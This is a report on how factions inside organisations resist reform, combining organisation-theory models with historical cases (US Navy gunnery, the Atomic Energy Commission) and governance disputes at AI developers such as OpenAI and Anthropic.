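# Internal factions resisting reform of organisations that build powerful technology

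## What reform, incumbents and factions mean inside an organisation

Internal resistance to reform is an effort by people inside an organisation to delay, weaken or reverse a change that its leaders have chosen. It has a long history in navies, armies, reactor programmes and space agencies, and has recurred at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, political scientists and organisation theorists have studied it, often using different terms for much the same events.

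In this report, a reform is a deliberate change in who holds power in an organisation or what rules it works by, pursued by people with a formal claim to decide on it, such as directors, a chief executive or a minister. A reform may be wise or self-serving, and in AI companies both sides of a dispute often call what they want reform. Staff can draft a change and campaign for it, but it becomes a reform only when somebody with the right to decide takes it up.

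A faction is a group of people inside the organisation who act together to influence its decisions. It may be a whole department or an informal group, such as engineers who came from the same university laboratory.

### A coalition with bargained goals

The American organisation theorist James March thought that even healthy firms have factions. In a 1962 paper, "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", he described the executive as a "political broker" who cannot settle conflict by paying everybody and getting them to agree on one overriding goal. A year later, Richard Cyert and March stated the premise in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces much of today's economics of internal organisation to these two works.

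On this view, what outsiders call the firm's goal is the result of continual bargaining among managers, engineers and shareholders, who want different things. Each group expects something in return for cooperating, which Cyert and March called a side payment. Some side payments are money, but much of what groups receive takes other forms, such as authority or personal treatment. A significant number of side payments are policy commitments, or promises about what the organisation will do. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. Such a promise is hard to write into a contract, but it determines what kind of school the faculty will work in.

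A reform therefore usually does more than change the organisation chart. It may cancel a commitment that a group received in return for its cooperation, and that group will see the change as a broken deal, even though the reformer sees it as a tidier structure. The incumbent coalition consists of the factions whose position, income, budget or way of working depends on the present arrangement. These factions may dislike one another and agree only that this particular change would hurt them.

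Cyert and March suggested that most managers spend far more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world, but they offered this as an impression, not a measurement. Gibbons concedes that economists have yet to model even the basics of the idea formally. The coalition view is better supported as a way of interpreting case studies than as a tested theory.

### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

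Economists have gone further with the narrower problem of bosses who have the right to decide but don't really decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

Their model has two people. A superior holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate searches for one. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him, but at the outset neither can tell the projects apart. By spending effort the superior learns all the payoffs with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice of her own might turn out worse. Hence:

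superior's expected payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort

subordinate's expected payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his effort

Here α is the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite project, and β is the fraction of b that he can expect from hers. Both measure how far their interests coincide.

The product (1 − E)e is the chance that the subordinate's proposal goes through unexamined. Suppose a busy superior has E = 0.2 and a diligent specialist has e = 0.8. She decides on her own knowledge in 20 per cent of cases, his proposal prevails in 64 per cent, and in the remaining 16 per cent neither knows enough to act. His proposal usually prevails even though she has given up none of her rights. Anything that lowers E shifts real authority to the subordinate, and Aghion and Tirole point to overload and urgency as common causes. Having several superiors can have the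 same effect if the subordinate can play them off against each other.

In the model, a subordinate with information that would make his superior's own enquiries easier gains by sharing it only if β exceeds e, that is, if a well-informed superior would serve him better than his own chance of getting his way. When their interests diverge enough, he keeps the information to himself. This is a problem for a reformer, because the people who know most about the present arrangement often stand to lose by changing it.

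In this basic version, though, the subordinate can hide things but cannot refuse to carry out what an informed superior chooses. Aghion and Tirole note that a right to quit matters only in a variant where the superior's choice would hurt the subordinate badly. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote on management in the 1930s, took refusal more seriously. He held that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. So real authority can rest on scarce skill or loyalty as well as on knowledge. A chief executive whose staff would leave with him, for example, has some real authority over the board that employs him.

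### Leaving and objecting

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or try to change the organisation from within by objecting, which he calls voice. Voice can range "from faint grumbling to violent protest", as Hirschman puts it in a passage quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*. Loyalty is the attachment that makes leaving harder, and so keeps people inside, where they may object.

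Hirschman at first thought voice was harder than exit, because objecting takes time and effort and everybody is tempted to let somebody else do it. He revised this view in an article that shares its main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, with the book (Hirschman, 1980). He argued that where the public interest is at stake, some people find the struggle rewarding in itself, "the next best thing to having that policy". Customers quietly leave a firm when its food tastes worse, but they complain when it becomes a health hazard. His evidence included American universities in the early 1970s, which generally chose to press companies over pollution and racial discrimination instead of selling their shares.

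Staff who think their employer's AI systems could be dangerous seem to fit the pattern, except that, unlike shareholders, they risk their salaries by complaining.

People can also combine leaving with objecting. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to draw attention to AI development that he considered irresponsible, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Staff can also make an exit threat, saying they will leave if a decision stands. The organisation then risks losing them if it ignores their objection, and they are still there to bargain.

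### From disagreement to overthrow

Most objections to a reform are ordinary disagreement, in which people argue against a proposal to those entitled to decide it and carry out the decision if they lose. Resistance begins when they act to stop a decision from taking effect. Quiet resistance does this without open refusal, by delaying, withholding resources, controlling information or complying in name only. Open revolt is a visible collective challenge to a decision or to the people who made it. An overthrow occurs when the incumbent coalition gets the reform reversed, the reformers removed, or both.

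Disagreement and quiet resistance can look identical from outside. An engineer who asks for another month of testing may need it, or may be stalling. If no test result would end the delay, the engineer is stalling, but a superior who knows less than the engineer will struggle to judge this. Leaders in that position may come to treat every objection as sabotage, while people who are stalling can usually give a technical reason.

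Whistleblowing differs from resisting reform. A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to somebody able to act on it, often a regulator or a journalist. This can happen when no reform is under way, and the whistleblower may not want to change who holds power. For example, an employee who tells a regulator that a required safety test never took place is blowing the whistle, while one who leaks a reorganisation plan in the hope that bad press will stop it is resisting reform. The two overlap when the reform itself is unlawful.

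### Two hard cases

A chief executive might order the members of a safety team to merge into the product teams. A safety team is the staff whose main job is to assess or reduce the dangers of the AI systems their employer builds. The order is a reform if it shifts power, but not if it only changes where people sit. Power shifts if the head of the safety team could previously delay a launch and each member now reports to a manager whose bonus depends on launching. The order is then a reform even if the team calls it a dismantling.

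The safety team is the incumbent here because its position depends on the present arrangement, even though it may be small, short of money and used to seeing itself as the organisation's conscience. Members who tell the chief executive that the merger is a mistake are disagreeing. Those who keep taking instructions from their old head and neglect the new work are resisting quietly. A joint public letter would be open revolt. Some members may leave, and rivals do hire such people. Jan Leike co-led the superalignment team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, before he joined Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If the chief executive had instead ordered that no model could ship without the safety team's signature, the product teams would have been the incumbents.

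A board's dismissal of a popular chief executive is a less obvious case of reform, because it changes no rules and leaves the office as it was. It still counts as a reform because the directors have the formal right to act and are changing who holds power. The incumbent coalition includes the executive and any staff whose projects or shares depend on that person staying, even junior employees who would never describe themselves as powerful. If they threaten to leave and the board gives way, that is an overthrow, even if nobody broke a rule and even if the dismissal was a mistake.

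"Incumbent" therefore describes a position relative to a proposed change, and people switch positions, sometimes within days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Mira Murati had already taken complaints about his management to the directors, and Ilya Sutskever gave him the news, but both then signed the staff letter demanding his return, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

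Anthropic's seven founders took longer to change roles. They were dissenters in 2020, when they left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that, under the company's plans for a stock-market listing, the same seven would direct a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters. If anybody now proposed to reduce founder control, the founders would be the incumbents.

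### Who holds what in an AI developer

The large AI developers have more centres of power than an ordinary firm, partly because some of them place a nonprofit or a trust above the board.

| Body | What it can grant | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | The chief executive's job; approval of major deals | Consent to a restructuring |
| Controlling nonprofit or trust | Seats on the board | Reappointment; at OpenAI, permission to release a model |
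| Executives | Budgets, posts, computing power | All of these, and information the board needs |
| Researchers | Scarce skill, knowledge of how the systems work | Effort, candour, their continued presence |
| Safety teams | Evidence that a system is fit for release | That evidence, or a signature where the rules require one |
| Investors | Capital | Further capital; votes, where their shares carry them |
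| Cloud partner | Computing power, often capital too | Capacity; consent, where a contract requires it |

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI's company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When this structure took effect in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general secured a term that lets a Foundation safety committee require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release.

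The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that these part-time directors have any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has ample formal authority but a low E. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, may raise it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to supply expertise.

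Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic says is designed to insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which summarises the company's October 2026 filing. Employees' special shares carry votes only on limited matters, and the class meant for strategic partners carries no general vote. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's own board, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes, whereas OpenAI's is part of the nonprofit.

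Executives control much of the information that reaches the other bodies. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. If her account is right, a false statement about the rules could have let the model be released without that review.

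Investors do not always have a say in how a developer is run. In 2023 OpenAI's investors had a share of profits but no formal influence, and the board did not warn them before it dismissed Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. A large cloud partner, whose data centres train and run the models, can influence a reform without a seat on the board, because the developer will need more capacity and has few other places to buy it. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), its agreement mattered most to the restructuring plan in May 2025. Microsoft later took a similar double role at Anthropic, agreeing to invest up to $5 billion while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing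 ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

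## Why people inside an organisation oppose reform

People may block a reform for different reasons. Some fear losing power, and others cannot tell whether they personally would gain. The organisation may depend on routines that nobody can change quickly, or its staff may be attached to the work they know. They may also have good grounds for thinking the reform is a mistake. A leader needs to know which reasons apply, because a guarantee that reassures an engineer worried about her job will not address a fault that another engineer has found in the plan.

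### Fear of losing power

If a reform makes an organisation better off as a whole, the winners could in principle pay the losers and still come out ahead. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that powerful groups in states still block such changes because of a political replacement effect: rulers oppose a beneficial change when it makes them more likely to lose power, along with the future income that power brings.

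In their model a ruler decides whether to adopt a reform that multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1, at no cost. The citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. Replacing a ruler who has not reformed costs them a share z of output, and replacing one who has reformed costs a share z′. Chance affects both costs, and either can be negative, since getting rid of an incompetent ruler may be a benefit in itself. But z′ tends to be lower than z, because reform enriches rivals and unsettles old loyalties. Any new ruler would adopt the reform. It follows that:

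a ruler who blocks the reform loses power if z < α − 1

a ruler who adopts it loses power if z′ < 0

If the ruler blocks reform, citizens can gain α − 1 by bringing in somebody who will reform, so they replace the ruler whenever they would lose less than that by doing so. If the ruler has already reformed, they have that gain and will remove the ruler only if the removal itself leaves them better off. Reform therefore takes away one motive for removing a ruler, but it also reduces what citizens lose by the removal.

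Which effect is larger depends on how secure the ruler was before the reform. Suppose the reform raises output by 10 per cent and halves the average cost of replacing the ruler. Suppose also that the actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 percentage points of its average.

| Average cost of replacing the ruler before reform, as a share of output | Chance of losing power by blocking | Chance of losing power by reforming |
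|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the paper's main result. Weak rulers reform to survive, and fully entrenched ones can reform safely. Rulers in between, who are fairly secure but could still fall, have a reason to block reform. The same reasoning suggests that a research division head who is already in trouble may welcome a reorganisation that a more secure colleague opposes.

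Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to argue that the landed aristocracies of nineteenth-century Britain and Germany were secure enough to let industry grow, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution and held industry back, at first even opposing railways. On an index of industrial output per head that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, and Russia from 6 to 20. These figures are consistent with the theory but are not a test of it, because the countries differed in many other ways. Russia's rulers changed their attitude after losing the Crimean War, which fits the model's further result that an outside threat often makes incumbents more willing to reform.

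The theory also explains why it is hard to compensate the losers, who cannot make anybody keep a promise to pay them once they have given up power. A group that keeps its power can take a share of the gains, and Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the British aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land. So if incumbents resist reform because they fear losing power, they should accept a financial loss that leaves them in control but refuse even a generous payment to give it up.

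The theory applies to fewer cases within an organisation. The model's ruler can refuse reform outright, whereas the opponents of a chief executive's reform are usually subordinates who must find some way to obstruct it. The theory also does not explain opposition from junior staff, who have little power to lose.

### Not knowing who will gain

Junior staff may oppose a reform that would benefit most of them because they can't tell in advance which of them would gain. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen even when everyone is rational, indifferent to risk and aware that a majority will gain.

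In their example, 40 per cent of the population works in a sector that is sure to benefit and 60 per cent works in one that will shrink. A third of the people in the shrinking sector will move and end up better off. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, so 60 per cent of the population gains and the average gain is 0.04. If people knew their own fates, the reform would pass by 60 to 40. But the people in the shrinking sector know only the odds, and each of them expects:

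(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067

They all vote against, and the reform fails by 60 to 40.

Employees can vote down a reform even when its gains are much larger than its losses. Suppose 100 employees vote on a reorganisation that would give 51 of them a gain of 5 each and the other 49 a loss of 1 each. 49 employees already know they will gain, and the other 51 know only that two of them will, but not which two. Each of those 51 expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, or about −0.76, and votes no. The reorganisation fails by 51 votes to 49, although it would have brought the staff a net benefit of 206.

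Uncertainty can also help a bad proposal pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, everybody votes for a reform that leaves 70 per cent of people slightly worse off, because each person has some chance of a large gain. Over time, however, uncertainty favours the present arrangement, because people who adopt a reform find out how it affects them and can repeal it if they dislike it, while people who reject one learn nothing and have no reason to vote differently next time.

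In the full model, workers are uncertain because they must pay to retrain before they discover how well they can do the new work. If they expect voters to repeal the reform soon, retraining may not be worth the cost, so they may oppose a reform they would have supported if it were permanent. Engineers who expect the next chief executive to undo a reorganisation are in a similar position.

If this explanation is right, a reform should be unpopular beforehand and popular afterwards. Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade liberalisation in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case an authoritarian government imposed the reform against the wishes of business, and business later became its strongest defender. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their paper in the same journal, gives another reason such reforms last. Once a reform is in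 place, people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it, including some who would have rejected it even if they had known in advance how they would fare.

The result depends on everyone's vote counting equally. If influence were proportional to what each person had at stake, the 49 sure winners in the reorganisation example, who would gain 245 in total, would easily outweigh colleagues who expect to lose 39 in total. The sure winners could offer to share the gains, but after the reform all the winners together would be a majority with a strong incentive to break the promise. Few companies let staff vote on a reorganisation, but Fernandez and Rodrik say the same result can arise when the decision follows the preferences of a median interest group. The model therefore applies best where a leader needs broad consent, as in a university department or a research laboratory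 whose members could easily leave.

### Structural inertia

A reform can also stall when nobody has a motive to stop it. In their 1984 article "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change", the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that resistance is a by-product of what makes organisations succeed. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organisation has to repeat the same routines under the same lines of authority. Organisations that are good at this tend to survive, but the repetition also makes them hard to change.

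Hannan and Freeman meant that such organisations do change, but more slowly than the world around them. They expected inertia to be strongest in an organisation's core features, such as its stated mission, form of authority and main technology, and to be greater in older and larger organisations.

Hannan later formalised the theory with other colleagues. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) derives the result that reorganising raises an organisation's risk of dying, and that the risk grows with the significance of the change and the time it takes. This is partly because people leave other work undone while they reorganise. At an AI developer, for instance, a new rule on who approves a model's release may force changes to testing, launch dates and bonuses, all of which take time from people who would otherwise be building or checking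 models. A companion paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, concludes that competition favours organisations that resist structural change, especially when people are worse at foreseeing its consequences.

The inertia explanation predicts that reform will go slowly even in departments that want it, that extra time and staff will help, and that organisations that have just reorganised will fail more often. The last prediction is hard to check because organisations in trouble are more likely to reorganise, and they may fail because of that trouble rather than the reorganisation.

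The theory is less useful for understanding factions, because it does not explain why one department fights a change that another of the same age and size accepts. It also risks circular reasoning, since an observer can label any failed reform "inertia" afterwards. The leading AI developers are also young compared with navies or car makers. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic later, so fierce resistance there probably needs another explanation.

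### Professional identity and the Sims gunnery case

People can identify so strongly with a tool or a way of working that they reject a better one. The historian Elting Morison (1950) described the best-known example, from the United States Navy at the start of the twentieth century, in an essay that later became famous as "Gunfire at Sea".

Before 1898 a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed a naval gun, set the barrel for the estimated range and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. He had to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. That year Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed that one of his pointers shot better than the others by working the elevating gear back and forth to counter the roll. Scott changed the gear ratio on all his guns so that every pointer could do this. He also mounted the telescopic sights so that the recoil no longer drove them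 into the pointer's eye, and he rigged a small moving target for daily practice. A pointer could now keep his gun on the target throughout the roll, a method called continuous-aim firing.

William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott on the China Station in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent 13 reports to Washington. In them he gave the British results and his own, described the training, and explained why American elevating gear and sights needed changing.

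At first nobody replied. Sims then used harsher language and sent copies to other officers. The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, the office in charge of gunnery equipment, replied that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie with the crews and the officers who trained them. He also declared continuous-aim firing impossible, because experiments had shown that five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not keep up with a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

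The bureau had run those experiments on land, at the Washington Navy Yard. At sea, a heavy gun tends to keep its angle while the ship rolls beneath it, so its crew needs much less force to keep it on target. British and American ships were already using the method when the chief declared it impossible. Officials later called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence.

Sims bypassed them by writing directly to President Theodore Roosevelt in November 1901, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *William Sowden Sims*, and in February 1902 he became Inspector of Target Practice. Morison dates the appointment to late 1902. As this report uses the terms, Sims's campaign became a reform only when Roosevelt took it up. The argument continued, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) later described a great deal of opposition among officers to such radical changes.

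The shooting improved greatly, though nobody can say by how much. In the war with Spain in 1898, American ships fired 9,500 shots and scored 121 hits, or 1.3 per cent. The following year, five ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, a single gunner made 15 hits in one minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25. Morison puts the overall gain in accuracy at about 3,000 per cent, but this is an exaggeration because it compares a whole squadron with one excellent gunner. *RAdm. William S. Sims*, a short biography, credits him with doubling the rate of hits and increasing the general effectiveness of fire by 500 per cent.

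Morison gives three reasons why the navy resisted improvements in gunnery. Some officers honestly did not believe the figures, and some had designed the equipment that Sims was criticising. He gives most weight to the third reason, a wish to protect the navy's way of life, which had grown up around its existing weapons. He thinks the officers sensed, correctly, that a change in gunnery would change much else, from daily routine to the design of ships. He sees the same attachment in Sims, who enjoyed rebelling and wrote that he wanted "scalps or nothing". Sims's tone made it hard for his opponents to give way without looking weak or foolish.

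Morison adds a case from the steel industry. Between 1864 and 1871 ten American companies took up the Bessemer process, a new way of making steel, and all but one brought in experienced British workers. These companies led at first, but their workers resisted every later refinement of the process. The exception, the Cambria Company, had hired Pennsylvania farm boys, who had no craft habits to defend, and by the end of the 1870s it was well ahead. The difference in workers may explain Cambria's success, but it is only one company and could have had other advantages.

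The gunnery case also does not separate identity from other reasons for resisting reform. Gunnery officers had little influence before the reform, but afterwards they became some of the most powerful people on a ship and were promoted accordingly. Other officers therefore had status to lose, so the replacement effect could explain their resistance equally well. Money mattered too, as the navy had earlier judged new sights for every gun an unnecessary expense, according to a post on the U.S. Naval Institute blog.

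Sims was also less alone than the legend suggests, as parts of the navy were already moving toward reform when the president stepped in. According to War on the Rocks, his commander-in-chief, Rear Admiral George Remey, made sure his papers reached Washington. *Laying the Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023) shows that another officer, Albert Niblack, was inspector before Sims and prepared the way for him.

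The best evidence for Morison's reading is the test itself, because officials who only wanted to know whether the method worked could have tried it on a ship. But the attachment did not last once results came in. In the 1890s Captain Robley Evans had dismissed an early telescopic sight as useless. By 1907 he was an admiral, and Scientific American's *Remarkable Target Practice by the Flagship of the Pacific Fleet* was praising his flagship's gunnery.

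### Sound knowledge, and the case against the word "resistance"

The Bureau of Ordnance was wrong, but it supported its answer with a calculation and a test, as engineers do when they are right. Insiders often know things that a reformer doesn't. Suppose a chief executive decides to save money by moving all of a company's training runs into one data centre, and the engineers object that a single power failure would then stop everything. They may also dislike the move for other reasons, but their motives don't affect whether the objection is true. The theory of inertia gives such objectors some general support, since it implies that reorganisations are dangerous and that people foresee their effects poorly.

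Some management scholars think reformers use the word "resistance" to avoid hearing objections of this kind. In "Challenging 'Resistance to Change'" (1999), Eric Dent and Susan Goldberg argued that people resist losing pay, status or comfort, or being told to do something they think will not work, rather than change itself. They traced the phrase "resistance to change" to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used it in the 1940s for forces that could lie anywhere in an organisation, including among managers. Later textbooks used it to mean a failing of subordinates that managers had to overcome. Dent and Goldberg wanted to drop the phrase.

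In "Resistance to Change: The Rest of the Story" (2008), Jeffrey Ford, Laurie Ford and Angelo D'Amelio argued that reformers help to produce the opposition they complain about, by breaking earlier promises or explaining the change badly, and then blame the staff for it. They also thought objections could be useful, because an objection keeps people discussing a proposal they might otherwise forget, and someone who objects has usually thought about the plan.

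This criticism applies to the bureau's opponents as well as to its officials. Some of the losing side's doubts were honest. Morison wrote half a century later, when everybody knew that Sims had been right, which made it easy to treat those doubts as a psychological problem.

The word "resistance" is still useful because some people obstruct a reform instead of arguing against it. An official might file a report unread, for example, or design a test that the new method will fail. Calling this resistance need not imply that the people doing it are wrong. An engineer may stall a reform that really is dangerous, and another may raise a correct objection mainly because he would lose his team.

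### Telling the explanations apart

Who objects, and what would satisfy them, are better guides than the reasons people give.

| Explanation | Who objects most | What should reduce the opposition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing power | People who would lose control of staff, budgets or decisions, even if their pay rose | A version that leaves their control intact | They give up control readily in return for money |
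| Not knowing who will gain | A large group who cannot tell where they will end up | Telling each person what job he or she will have | Likely winners stay opposed after they learn this |
| Structural inertia | Nobody in particular; supporters are slow too | More time, staff and training | The same people carry out other large changes quickly |
| Professional identity | People who built or mastered the present system | Results that they see for themselves | New recruits object just as strongly |
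| Sound knowledge | People close to the work, including some who would gain from the reform | Correcting the specific fault | The objection changes each time somebody answers it |

A reformer can test why people oppose a change before committing to all of it. If the list of new posts is published and only those who lose out still object, uncertainty was probably holding back the rest. Offering to let a division head keep her budget but lose her veto over launches may show whether she is defending resources or control.

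The two sides of a technical dispute can agree in advance on a test, including who will run it, under what conditions, and what result would settle the matter. People with a sound objection have good reason to accept a fair test, while people who are protecting a position may keep finding fault with the conditions. Such complaints are justified when the test is badly designed, as Sims's would have been against any trial held on dry land.

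The timing of opposition is weaker evidence of its cause. If opposition fades within months of a reform, people may have been unsure how the reform would affect them and have since found out. They may also have been attached to their old work and grown used to the new work, or the people with the best objections may have left.

A group or a single person can also have mixed motives. OpenAI employees who held shares in 2023 had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back, and many may also have believed that the board had made a mistake. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive mattered, but they can check whether an objection is correct without knowing why somebody raised it.

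## Quiet resistance through delay, compliance in name and control of information

People who oppose a reform can accept it and then let it fail. After the board and chief executive approve it, the people who have to find the money, do the work and report on progress may be the same ones who argued against it.

### How an accepted reform fails

Suppose the board of an AI developer orders that an independent team test every model before release. The product managers argue against the order, lose and promise to comply.

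The managers might begin by asking for time. They might say that the team needs a charter, that the charter needs legal advice, and that the next launch is too close to wait for either. Any one of these requests may be reasonable, but the old arrangement continues while the board grants them. If the director who championed the tests leaves the following year and her successor has other priorities, the board may never raise the matter again. A reform with only one strong sponsor is especially easy to defeat by delay.

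If the team does start work, it may lack the resources it needs. Managers who control the budget can cut its funding without announcing it, by leaving posts vacant or spending the money on something with a similar name. At an AI developer, leaders can also promise computing power to safety researchers and then give it to other projects.

A reform can also exist only on paper. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because regulators, customers or the public expect them, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, managers tend to keep the procedure but separate it from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, professionals work unobserved, and data on results disappear. A hospital might count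 the patients it treats but not the patients it cures. Similarly, the testing team could sign a form for every model, and the board could count the forms without checking the tests.

Meyer and Rowan add that people inside and outside such organisations avoid checking, because an inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. They thought that much of the good faith was real, and they took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Decoupling can happen without anyone opposing a reform, so a board that finds a reform exists only in name can't conclude from this alone that somebody deliberately undermined it.

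An organisation can absorb its critics. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming. He meant bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to it. Sometimes they receive a title and a share of the responsibility but no power. For instance, a critic of the product managers might join an advisory panel and then have to keep its discussions confidential. Co-optation can also backfire. The TVA gave agricultural colleges and farm organisations a part in running its farm programme to win their support, and they used it to turn the agency away from some of its conservation aims.

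Finally, subordinates can control what the board learns. If a report passes through four managers and each removes one caveat, it may mislead the board without containing a false sentence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such filtering lowers E, the chance that a superior knows enough to choose for herself.

### Emergency cooling at the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development division, was in charge of new reactor designs and of research into the safety of existing ones. Primack and von Hippel (1974) clearly sympathise with the commission's critics in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, but they quote the hearing transcripts at length.

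The dispute was about what happens when a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material still produces enough heat to melt the core, so an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so. In late 1970 engineers at an AEC test station in Idaho tried this on a small model, and steam swept the emergency water out through the break. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail. But the test cast doubt on the computer programs the AEC used to judge real systems, because they had predicted that the model would work.

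A task force of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote interim rules for emergency cooling systems, and the commissioners adopted them on 29 June 1971. Every reactor already operating or awaiting a licence could meet them. Four weeks earlier, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed these systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had told the task force that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had begun to swell and rupture at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the rules allowed. The AEC stopped paying for the experiments in June, soon after these results began to appear.

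Most of these doubts became public only when the AEC held hearings on the rules, on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) records that sixty citizens' groups took part as a coalition, before a hearing board of AEC employees. The coalition threatened a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released many of its staff's memos. Other documents reached the coalition's lawyer in unmarked envelopes.

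Between 1965 and 1968, Shaw's division diverted or did not spend $12 million, or 8.5 per cent, of the money Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. The division also edited reports. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for a contractor, testified that his staff had to remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", in a sense, but said reports should contain facts and not speculation. Haire thought the division wanted to avoid the burden of answering questions from the public.

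William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote to headquarters in December 1971 that he and his colleagues were not certain the rules would work. One of his superiors then telephoned to ask for the letter back, saying it was only a draft, but Cottrell later testified that it was not.

The AEC also had an advisory committee on reactor safety, which had urged realistic tests for years with little effect. Siess (1972) told the AEC's chairman in a letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, that the committee would advise the public only through written consensus reports and that no member should take part in the hearings. The head of the task force later admitted under questioning that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the rules. A consensus report could have left those concerns out. Minutes held by the Nuclear Regulatory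 Commission also record a member's complaint that the AEC's regulatory staff had not arranged for the committee to see a 1970 report that raised questions about core cooling. The staff may have held the report back deliberately or overlooked it, and the member himself called his complaint a small one.

Some people who spoke up lost their positions. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job in January 1972, and he said that he had to "consider it as a promotion". After Haire testified, his employer put him in charge of "program development" and denied that this was a reprisal.

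Competing priorities could explain why Shaw's division spent safety money elsewhere, since people in the laboratories believed his real ambition was to build the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. They explain less well why the division cut the implications of a failed test from a finished report. The editing deprived Shaw's superiors of information they needed. In April 1972 the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, was reportedly upset to find the basis of the rules in doubt after his staff had assured him it was sound.

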